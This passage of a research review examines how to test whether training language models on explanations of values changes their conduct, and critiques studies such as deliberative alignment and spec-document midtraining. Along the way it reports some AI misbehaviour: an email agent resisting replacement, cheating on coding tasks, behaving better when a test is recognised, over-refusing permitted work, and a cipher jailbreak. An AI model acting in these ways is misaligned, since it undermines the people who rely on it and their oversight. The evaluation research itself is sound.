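A model can also acquire a habit that looks like a value on most tests. Google DeepMind tried to teach "appropriate agency" with examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". According to the team, a model trained on a dataset full of situations that call for a trait learns to show that trait always.

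The team built a three-step search to find such patterns before training. First, a language model reads batches of transcripts and lists recurring features of structure, rhetoric or behaviour. The program then merges the lists and keeps features that appeared in more than one batch. Finally, a grader for each remaining feature counts how often that feature occurs in a larger sample.

The search found two patterns that each occurred in more than 20 per cent of the data. One was opening the response by validating the user's emotions, and the other was directly agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise in the first sentence. The team suspected that emotional validation was leading the model to endorse delusions, so it removed the examples containing each pattern in turn and retrained. Validating openings fell from 26 to 20 per cent of responses, and openings that directly agreed or disagreed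 fell from 52 to 41 per cent. The delusion score hardly changed in either case, and all three models trained on synthetic conversations remained much better than the baseline.

This is some evidence that the improvement did not depend on those two habits, though the filtering reduced them only modestly. It also shows that training can change how a model writes without changing its score. In a comparison of explanations and bare examples, the same search would be most useful if run on both training sets. If 40 per cent of the explained responses, but only 5 per cent of the bare ones, ended by referring the matter to a supervisor, the model trained on explanations might learn to refer everything to a supervisor. If referral was usually right in the test, researchers would mistake the effect of that habit for an effect of the explanations.

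### Stating a value, recognising a violation and acting

Google DeepMind also asked its models abstract questions such as "What are three important values?", and a grader scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the list of traits. Midtraining raised this score much more than fine-tuning alone did. The first midtrained models could recall the traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation.

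Baines and colleagues measured the same gap in Dispatch with a quiz that had 14 questions on each of the Charter's seven clauses. One question asked which of two eligible crews the Charter prefers, and the options included the busier crew and the crew with more deferrals. They also asked how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the models would apply shipping rules to an unrelated subject. The Charter models trained with and without conflicting examples chose very different crews but gave similar results on these tests.

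Recognising a violation in someone else's conduct is a separate skill from stating a value or acting on it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B identified only 4 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, yet it had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between these two measures was 0.02. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the small model's good score may be partly due to its inability to complete the tasks.

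An experimenter can use the same warehouse facts for all three tests.

| Test | Question or task | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What should an agent do when a check is late?" | The model did not learn the content |
| Recognition | The model reads a log and an email, and says whether the clerk acted honestly | It knows the content but can't apply it to a case |
| Action | The model has the log open and a supervisor who wants 13:55 | It can judge the case but acts otherwise, or lacks the skill to act |

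If explanations improve only recall, the model has learned only to talk about honesty. If they improve recognition and action by similar amounts, the model may be acting more honestly because it understands the situation better. If action improves in scenarios that both models judge correctly, that is better evidence that the explanations changed how much weight honesty has in the model's choices.

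### Python 4, or success by another route

A model can also reach the right result without using what it was supposed to learn. Baines and colleagues studied Python 4, an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons and counting list positions from one. The four held-out rules appeared only in midtraining documents. Under these rules, programmers write AND in capitals, put underscores in large numbers, multiply matrices with a built-in operator, and use a negative index to leave an item out of a list.

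The researchers midtrained three models on between 22 million and 200 million tokens about the language and fine-tuned them on 256 or 1,024 examples, nine tenths of which were Python 4 solutions. Success on coding problems rose with more documents, more fine-tuning and larger models, although the benefit of extra documents levelled off. Success also rose on problems whose reference solutions used the held-out rules, but this was little evidence that the models had learned those rules, because almost all of their solutions were workarounds. To multiply two matrices, for instance, a model would work through nested lists instead of using the matrix multiplication operator.

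Baines and colleagues therefore wrote separate questions that each required one rule. The table gives the percentage of answers that used the held-out rule.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 25 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 59 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75 | 68 | 50 |

Models with no Python 4 documents used these rules about 1 per cent of the time or less, so the models given the documents had learned something from them, which fine-tuning then gradually weakened. Over the same period, GLM's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The examples contained no held-out rules, so the models may have learned from the examples to write Python 4 without those rules. The decline was not uniform, since GLM grouped large numbers slightly more often after 1,024 examples than before fine-tuning. Each figure comes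 from one training run.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. In a version of Gemma 4 31B that could reason before answering, use of the held-out rules rose during training but levelled off at about 20 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for the demonstrated rules. Both rates had started very low, which may be why there was no decline. The model still solved nearly all the relevant coding problems using workarounds.

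These rules are arbitrary conventions, and nobody gave the models a moral reason to follow them, but scores in value training can have the same ambiguity. An agent may enter the true time because the auditor needs it or because the tool fills it in by default. To separate these explanations, the scenario must make the default time wrong, just as the single-rule questions ruled out nested lists.

### Neutral tasks and a difference in differences

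A neutral task needs the same skills as the value scenario but involves no temptation. For the late refrigeration check, the agent could have the same log, tools and number of emails, but enter the time of a punctual check and attach a note. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, pairs each risky task with a harmless "capability twin" and excludes the pair if the agent fails the twin. When two arms are compared, this rule can leave them with different sets of scenarios, so the experimenter should also report results on all the pairs. An agent may fail a twin because it lacks the skill or because it refuses a harmless request, and the completion check can't distinguish the two.

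A difference-in-differences calculation uses all the pairs. Let V be the percentage of value scenarios in which the agent completes the right action, and N the percentage of neutral tasks it completes. With E for the explained arm and 0 for the bare one,

D = (V_E − V_0) − (N_E − N_0).

The first bracket is the gain on value scenarios, and the second is the part of that gain that better skill might explain. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers 100 value scenarios and 100 neutral tasks.

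| Arm | Neutral task completed | True time entered | False time entered | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare examples | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Explanations | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Explanations, with damaged tool use | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

For the arm with working tools, D = (81 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 11. The explanations raised honest entries by 21 percentage points, and 10 of those points could reflect skill.

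The damaged arm shows how the method can fail. It enters half as many false times as the bare arm, so counting only harm would suggest a great improvement. Yet of the runs that reached an entry, 75 per cent were honest in both arms (30 of 40 in the damaged arm and 60 of 80 in the bare arm). The damaged model chooses honestly at the same rate but reaches the choice less often. Subtraction still gives D = (30 − 60) − (40 − 80) = 10, which looks like a value effect. The formula assumes that skill adds or removes the same number of points on both kinds of task. When an agent needs both skill and the right choice to succeed, losing skill lowers the score less on the task where it already made some wrong choices.

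Dividing the number of honest entries by the total number of entries is then safer than subtracting. The share of entries that are honest is 75 per cent for bare examples, 90 per cent for working explanations and 75 per cent for the damaged arm. This measure also has a weakness, because a damaged agent may reach an entry only in the easiest scenarios, where honesty may also be easiest. If the two calculations disagree, the experimenter should repair the model's tool use and run the comparison again.

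General benchmarks are a poor substitute for neutral tasks. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to have a character or a hidden flaw. Most kept their MMLU scores but followed instructions less well and expressed less coherent preferences. In one case, the share of responses with properly formed reasoning fell from 100 to 56 per cent. Commenters objected that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less closely, and a developer of the model with broken reasoning said reasoning had been deliberately left out of its training. Even so, anyone who checked only MMLU would have missed these changes.

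### Cases where the value calls for helping

Neutral tasks detect a loss of skill, but not whether a model has become too cautious. An honest agent should correct a mistyped date in a log, even though editing logs looks suspicious. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built sets of four tasks. The tasks in each set share a workflow but vary independently in whether they look risky and whether the agent has permission. A warehouse version might look like this.

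| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Enter the time of today's check | "Tidy" late times so that they match the schedule |
| Looks risky | Overwrite a week of times after the auditor approves a correction for a faulty clock | Falsify a week of times before an inspection |

GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5 per cent of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Yang and colleagues found that in 16 of 17 systems, the most common failure within a pair was to block the forbidden task but also fail the permitted one. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B, with its restraint removed, completed 90.2 per cent of the permitted tasks, against 37.1 per cent for the ordinary version, but behaved safely in only 66.4 per cent of the forbidden ones, against 97.4 per cent.

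The ordinary tasks show when a model scores as safe because it lacks skill. SmolLM3-3B was safe on 78.7 per cent of the disguised forbidden tasks but handled only 2.6 per cent of all tasks correctly, so its safety score is little evidence of good values.

The scoring rule must also give caution no free credit. In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, and the headline score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. If π is the proportion of unsafe records, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

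F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of 21 real models, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. A value test can avoid the problem by averaging two success rates, one for cases that call for refusal and one for cases that call for help. An agent that always refuses then scores 50 per cent.

### Two arms with opposite values

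Like swapping reasons, training two arms toward opposite values can separate a value effect from a change in ability that both arms share. Charter and Coin are opposites, but the Charter is harder to carry out. A fairer pair for the warehouse would be openness and discretion. One arm's documents would say that an agent should volunteer every delay to the auditor, and the other's that it should report only what the auditor asks about. Both values are defensible, and sending or withholding a message takes little skill.

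Let Y₊ be the percentage of delays that the open arm volunteers, Y₋ the figure for the discreet arm, and Y₀ the figure for an arm trained on neutral text. Then

value effect = (Y₊ − Y₋) / 2

common shift = (Y₊ + Y₋) / 2 − Y₀.

With invented scores of 80, 30 and 50, the value effect is 25 points and the common shift is 5. With scores of 64, 60 and 50, the value effect is only 2 points and the common shift is 12. In the second case, an experimenter who had trained only the open arm would have seen a gain of 14 points and probably credited it to openness, though it might have come from longer messages or from noticing more of the delays.

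To test the effect of explanations as well as the stated values, the experiment needs to train models on each value with and without its reasons, which makes four arms besides the neutral one. The effect of the explanations is how much they increase the difference in behavior between models trained on the two values. Better general ability could still add to this increase, because a model that reads scenarios better may apply either value more consistently. Testing on neutral tasks would show whether the models trained with explanations had become better readers.

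### Predicting behaviour without the explanation

Researchers can also test whether a stated principle predicts what the model does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to make their descriptions of their own behaviour agree with that behaviour. They changed the descriptions in one version, the behaviour in another and both in a third. They then wrote 400 test requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the trained model would refuse each request, sometimes with the trained model's stated rule and sometimes without it.

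The predictions made without the rule are the baseline. Anyone can guess that an assistant will refuse to help build a bomb, so a rule that promises this refusal deserves no credit for the correct guess. The measure, which comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, much as Liu and colleagues' measure of transfer does:

G = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule).

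A negative value means that the rule misled the predictor.

Training the descriptions raised G from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on a separate safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but G was −0.29, so the model's stated rules remained a poor guide to its conduct. This model also refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent before training, while its MMLU score barely changed.

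In a value experiment, the predictor would receive the explanation from the training text and try to predict the choices of both arms. The baseline removes what the predictor can guess from the scenario and from general knowledge of how assistants behave. Suppose the explanation "people who were not here rely on this log" gives G = 0.4 for the explained arm and 0.1 for the arm trained on bare examples. The explained arm's choices would then follow the explanation more closely than common sense or ordinary good conduct would account for. If G were 0.4 for both arms, the explanation would describe a value the model already had, or one it learned just as well from the bare examples.

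The baseline does not control for general caution. If a model has started to refuse almost everything, the predictor may improve only because the explanation sounds strict. Telling the predictor, in both conditions, each model's overall refusal rate would correct for this. The test also needs both cases where the rule requires refusal and cases where it allows an answer. Pres and colleagues found that their models tended to end up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. They also found that Qwen3-8B was so permissive that there were few refusals for its rule to explain.

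They also trained a control model whose rewards came from a judge that scored its responses without reference to any stated rule. In a test where Gemini used the model's rule to write new requests that the model should refuse or accept, this control did slightly better than the model trained to obey its own rule. Most of the improvement on this test probably came from a judge's rewards for good responses, and without the control, researchers could easily have credited it to the rule.

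## Which published comparisons meet these conditions?

None of the eleven comparisons in the table below meets every condition. The three-spec test by Li and colleagues comes closest to measuring what reasons contribute, because it is the only one that compared reasons with other guidance of equal length. Most of the others compared text containing reasons with less text, or with text that also taught different actions.

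Four of the eleven need a fuller account, which follows the table. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach models to reason about written safety policies before answering. Li and colleagues used part of that method as the baseline for their main safety experiment, in which they added documents about a spec. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compares documents about animal welfare with question-and-answer pairs.

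"Same behaviour" means the training texts in all arms teach the same actions. "Unclear" means there is too little information to judge. In the last column, "Not met" means only that no replication by another team is known.

| Comparison | Same behaviour | Same tokens | Placebo or information control | New scenarios | Capability checks | Several seeds | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
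| Honeypot responses | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Unclear | Unclear | Not met |
| Difficult advice | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Unclear | Unclear | Partly met |
| Cheese preferences | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Three specs | Unclear | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Unclear | Met | Not met |
| Dispatch | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
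| OpenAI's midtraining study | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Unclear | Unclear | Partly met |
| Gemini traits | Partly met | Unclear | Not met | Met | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Deliberative alignment | Not met | Not met | Unclear | Partly met | Partly met | Unclear | Partly met |
| Spec documents before safety fine-tuning | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Unclear | Met | Partly met |
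| Rewards for beneficial traits | Not met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Animal-welfare documents | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Unclear | Not met |

### Verdicts on the earlier experiments

In the honeypot experiment, the actions may have changed along with the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues matched the number of transcripts but not their length, and they did not include an arm trained on equally long responses without the ethical reasoning.

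The difficult-advice dataset was far smaller than the synthetic honeypot dataset, so its size can't explain its success. However, the rewriting step may have improved the advice as well as the reasons. Google DeepMind also fine-tuned Gemini on requests for difficult advice and saw better conduct in agentic tests. This suggests that training on advice can improve actions too, but it doesn't show whether the reasons were necessary.

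The cheese experiment is the only one that fully matched behaviour, but its documents also taught the wider value directly. A reproduction by Baines and colleagues raises further doubt about the result on Llama, the model used in the original experiment. They found that affordability documents followed by cheese conversations did no better than the cheese conversations alone, on either Llama or OLMo. Those were single runs, so they justify caution but don't refute the original result.

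The three-spec comparison is the best-controlled test of reasons so far because it uses equal token counts and four seeds. However, it is unclear whether the three models trained on the same responses, and specs of equal length may not settle the same number of cases.

Dispatch controls better for the amount of training, using both neutral text and documents about the opposite motive. The Charter documents gave no advantage on the clauses that the demonstrations covered, so they had not simply made one group better at the task. But the documents mixed reasons with rules and worked cases, so although Dispatch is good evidence about the effect of training on documents, it is only weak evidence about the effect of the reasons in them.

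OpenAI's midtraining study used documents in which AIs behave badly as an unusually informative control. But those documents differed from the others in the AIs' conduct as well as their reasons, and the study had no arm trained on unrelated text. It is also a partial replication of the work by Tice and colleagues.

The Gemini study used varied tests and checked for lost ability, but it didn't include a version without the reasons, so its results can't show how much the reasons added.

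### Deliberative alignment

Training models on reasoning about written principles predates the 2026 experiments. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues developed deliberative alignment for OpenAI's o-series, a line of models that reason before answering. They blamed many safety failures on existing training, which made models respond at once, even in complicated cases, and infer the safety standards from large sets of labelled examples. Earlier methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles to produce the labels, but the model being trained learned only from the labels.

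The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give this model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer.
3. Use a judge model that can read the policy to select good responses. Delete the policy from the prompt, then fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policies supplies the reward.

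The policy is missing from the prompt in the third step, so the model has to learn its content well enough to recall it. Kutasov and colleagues also deleted their injected paragraph before training. However, deliberative alignment trains the model to cite a policy in its private reasoning, while in the honeypot responses the model gave its reasons openly.

In a published example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how an adult website can take payments that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the message and identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around its training. It then recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses.

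OpenAI compared o1, a model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the main tests, o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A general increase in caution therefore can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in training.

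These comparisons use finished products from three companies, though, and the models differ in far more than their safety training. Even between the two OpenAI models, o1 has the advantage of reasoning at length before it answers. Such a comparison can show that a method is good enough to use, but not that the policies in the training text caused the results.

Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. They concluded that the supervised stage gives the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. These ablations distinguish the effects of the two training stages, but they can't show whether the model learned from the reasons or the actions, because every supervised example contained both the policy reasoning and the answer it led to. Isolating the effect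 of the reasons would require a version trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports a more direct comparison. Its baseline is refusal training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The alternative trains the model to reason about safety for each request, using reasoning text written to follow a set of guidelines. The model trained on reasoning resisted unfamiliar attacks significantly better. But it learned from longer responses and writes more before it answers, so the result has the same confounds of length and test-time computation as deliberative alignment.

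*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model. If the arms of an experiment started from different base models, it could therefore find a difference in safety that the reasons did not cause.

### Adding documents about the spec

Li and colleagues built their strongest baseline from deliberative alignment. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations that followed their safety spec, with a chain of thought before each answer. In another arm, they trained the models on documents about the spec before fine-tuning them. They tested all the models on the scenario in which an email agent faces replacement.

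The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour in per cent. It includes the results Li and colleagues reported and those Baines and colleagues obtained by retesting the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
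| Spec documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

On Qwen2.5, the conversations lowered the reported rate by 20 percentage points, and the documents lowered it by another 43. On Qwen3, the conversations lowered it by 40 points and the documents by only 7 more. A developer working only with Qwen3 might reasonably have decided that the documents were not worth adding.

Li and colleagues describe these results as substantially better than deliberative alignment. But their baseline reproduces only that method's supervised stage and omits reinforcement learning, which Guan and colleagues found to refine the reasoning. The full method might have done better, particularly on Qwen2.5, where the baseline left much room for improvement.

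Both arms in this comparison trained on responses that included written reasoning, and one arm also trained on documents. The result therefore shows what the documents add, but provides little evidence about whether including reasons is better than leaving them out. The arm with documents also trained on 41 million more tokens, and the other arm had no control text to match them.

Another comparison from the same experiment is more relevant to whether one kind of explanation can replace another. Both versions of Qwen did better when trained on the documents and then on conversations without reasoning than when trained only on conversations with reasoning. Li and colleagues consider this useful because developers who want to monitor a model's chain of thought may prefer not to train on it directly. But the documents also contained more information and far more text, so the result does not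 show that a given reason is better taught through documents.

Evidence from other work on documents is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026) found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or faced conflict after fine-tuning.

### What another team could reproduce

The retested rates in the table are all within four percentage points of the reported ones. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and obtained similar results. On Qwen3, the retrained model with documents scored 10.9 per cent, almost the same as the released one.

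This is the most thorough outside check of any result in the first table. Baines and colleagues reused Li and colleagues' midtrained weights, conversations and test, but rebuilt the training code and the general instruction data, which Li and colleagues had not released. The check therefore confirms the measurements and the effect of the fine-tuning, but it does not show that a second team would get the same benefit if it started with the spec and wrote its own documents.

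The check was less favourable to another claim in the original paper, that models trained on the documents resist fine-tuning examples that contradict the spec. Li and colleagues had measured harmful behaviour as the share of contradictory examples rose. With no contradictory examples, the rate for Qwen2.5 was about 50 per cent with the documents and 70 per cent without them. But in their main experiment, the rates for the same two conditions were 5 and 48 per cent.

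Baines and colleagues' own measurements agree with the main experiment. A model that already misbehaves half the time has little room to get worse, so its curve will look flat even if contradictory examples affect it strongly. When they started from the lower rate, harmful behaviour on Qwen2.5 rose steeply. Qwen3 deteriorated more slowly and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples contradicted the spec. At every dose they tried, the models with documents behaved better than those without.

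The new contradictory examples could explain some of the difference. The original ones were not available, so Baines and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write an opposite response to each of the 9,963 training questions and kept the 9,199 that passed a three-vote check. These may have been more strongly contradictory than the originals. But they cannot explain the disagreement at the start of the curve, where neither team used any contradictory examples.

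### Rewarding behaviour without explanatory documents

The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI are strong evidence that training on behaviour can generalise even if the model doesn't also learn the reasons, although training on synthetic honeypots brought little benefit outside the honeypot tests.

They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before visitors arrive in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. Under the criteria, the answer should preferably find a way to avoid the update. If it can't, it should include a small trial group,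 a plan for reversing the change and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

The team then trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. One copy trained on OpenAI's standard data. For the other, the team replaced 5 per cent of that data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. According to the shorter account by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the team did not train either copy on synthetic documents about the traits beforehand.

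The copy trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests outside the training set, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. The topics included deception, cheating on tasks, harmful requests and medical advice, and many of the tests came from other research groups.

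In a further experiment, the team trained a model only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests unrelated to medicine. On coding problems that cannot be solved honestly, for instance, its score for avoiding cheats rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the team instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests. Similar topics in training and testing therefore can't explain the whole effect.

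In the most useful control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same 5 per cent of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This copy showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the copy rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Working through morally difficult situations was not enough to improve the model without rewards for handling them well.

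The team also checked for several of the side effects that can be mistaken for better values. The trained model refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals account for only part of the improvement.

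Improved general ability is harder to rule out as an explanation for the better results. The trained model's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA rose from 71.5 to 76.2 per cent, and its success on a difficult software-engineering test rose from 23.4 to 30.5 per cent. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the training did no damage. But a model that knows more medicine will give safer medical advice even if its values have not changed. Better coding skill is a less convincing explanation for a fall in deception, so improved ability probably affects some of the 53 tests much more than others.

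Another check used prompts from real use of OpenAI's models, which are less likely to look like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16 evaluations, but by an average of only 3.6 points. For the overall average to be 9.1, the gain on the other 37 must have averaged about

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points.

The smaller gain on real prompts could mean that the model behaved better partly because it recognised tests. It could also mean that the baseline already handled ordinary requests well, leaving less to improve. The two sets of tests measure different things, so the averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

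The improvements also withstood some attempts to make the model behave worse. A prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser reduced the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but reduced the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for careful medical advice helped both about equally, so the trained model had not become insensitive to instructions in general. The trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but in that experiment the team compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning of any kind.

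This model may have learned to give reasons because its score depended on them. One of the rewarded traits, metacognitive transparency, includes explaining one's thinking, and the criteria often include stating uncertainty or risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model learned good behaviour without learning reasons. It does refute the stronger claim that a value spreads to new situations only if developers first supply text explaining it. No arm received explanatory text, so we don't know whether it would have widened the effect further.

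### Documents that avoid moral argument

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh take the opposite approach, using documents about animal welfare that deliberately leave out the moral case for it. The documents resemble institutional reports and policy papers. They describe organisations that consider animal welfare and get better results, such as greater efficiency or more innovation, without ever saying that anyone ought to care about animals.

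The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 of these documents and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, in which an assistant responds compassionately to questions about animals. They tested both on 26 new questions, and a language model judged each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether it considered the animals' interests or offered a less harmful alternative. The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4 per cent.

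The 36-point gap favors documents, but the two arms had very different amounts of training. One model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and the other from 0.19 million tokens of the assistant's answers, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say that the result compares two training procedures and does not isolate the effect of the format.

The documents' success without moral argument is more relevant to the question of reasons. They did give practical reasons for compassion, since they associated it with success. But a developer who had seen a similar rise after training on documents full of ethical reasoning might have credited that reasoning. The same caution applies to interpreting results from the Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents.

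Some of the effect may come from what the documents say about AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made one version of the documents in which AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals, and another that recommends concern for animals without mentioning AI. Training on the first produced the more compassionate model. This fits the suspicion from the cheese experiment that a model can learn a value just by reading that assistants like itself have it.

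The study does include a proper control for topic. The researchers used the same process to generate documents about urban density, a subject they considered politically similar, and trained a model on those. It scored 44.8 per cent on the animal questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for the model trained on animal-welfare documents. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards people, although its documents never mentioned them, and this difference remained after further instruction training. The 11-point lead over the urban-density model is better evidence of a learned value than the 36-point lead over the model trained on short conversations, because the urban-density model had a comparable amount and kind of training.

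The advantage over conversations did not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh continued training both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Further ordinary training | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The document-trained model had lost much of its gain, but the other model had also improved by 11 points without further training data about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this comes from differences in structure between their conversations and the ordinary instruction data. If so, the benchmark measures how a model writes answers as well as the weight it gives to animal welfare. In a separate experiment with base models, general instruction training alone raised scores from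 about 10 per cent to 17–20 per cent.

The kind of later training also seems to matter. In another of their experiments, ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning with a general reward for helpfulness did not. The benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, though the rewards in that case were for harmlessness. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model after midtraining would need to test whether the value survives that fine-tuning.

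## What would a study that meets all the conditions look like?

A study could meet every condition at modest cost if it taught one value, kept the responses short and let a program choose the actions. The value could be openness, with discretion as its opposite. An open agent and a discreet agent would both keep true records, but only the open one would mention a problem before anyone asked.

### Eight arms

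In the training examples, an agent keeps refrigeration logs, delivery lists or repair registers. In one, a check due at 14:00 was done at 14:20, and the program has the agent enter 14:20 and send the auditor a message about the delay. In a third of the examples, nothing has gone wrong and the agent sends no message. Without these, a model could score well by messaging someone every time.

Each prompt has 300 tokens and each action has 40. In the arm with reasons, a 160-token reason follows the action. One such reason begins, "The auditor was not in the building and has only the log to go on." The action comes first so that the model learns to act without first writing a reason, and so that shuffled reasons are a fair control.

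| Arm | Text after the action | What a comparison with the reasons arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why people need to know about the problem | – |
| Bare examples | None | Whether adding reasons to existing examples helps at all |
| Placebo text | A description of the building | Whether reasons do more than text of equal length |
| Shuffled reasons | The same words in random order | Whether the sense of the reasons matters, or only the vocabulary |
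| Subrules | Instructions that settle the same cases | Whether a justification adds anything to the guidance it implies |
| More bare examples | None, but 40,000 examples in place of 8,000 | Whether further demonstrations would do as well |
| Discretion, bare | None | (with the next arm) Whether reasons strengthen whichever value they support |
| Discretion, with reasons | Why an agent should not volunteer every problem | (with the previous arm) The same |

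In the discretion arms, the agent enters 14:20 and sends nothing. Its reason might be that sending a message about every short delay would make the important ones easy to miss. The 40,000 bare examples contain 1.6 million trained tokens, the same number as the reasons arm.

The subrules need the most preparation. Their writer, who has not seen the final test, keeps adding rules until people who read them can settle as many practice scenarios as people who read the reasons. The full list won't fit into 160 tokens, but each response needs only a few rules, so the arm can cover the whole list over 8,000 responses and still match the reasons in length.

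A model with about 12 billion parameters is a sensible starting point, because the documents had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model in the shipping experiments. Two passes through 8,000 examples, in batches of 32, take 500 updates. Each row of a batch should hold one whole example, with no packing. Baines and colleagues turned off packing for their demonstrations because it changes which examples share a batch, which would confound a comparison between arms. For each new run, the experimenter draws a new two thirds of a larger pool of scenarios and uses it in every arm, so that the result does not depend on a single selection.

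The main test has 500 held-out scenarios. In one, a translation agent notices that it left a clause out of a contract that the client has already forwarded. The reasons are enough to determine what the agent should do in every scenario, but the subrules are enough in only half of them. The score is the withholding rate, the percentage of scenarios in which the agent does not report the problem. The study also includes 250 neutral tasks, which require the same tools but contain no problem to report.

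If the model can reason before answering, the experimenter should test it both with reasoning on and with reasoning off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model declined opportunities to expand its own resources almost as often as a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often. A study that tested only one setting could miss a change in values of that size.

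### Why the training run is the unit of evidence

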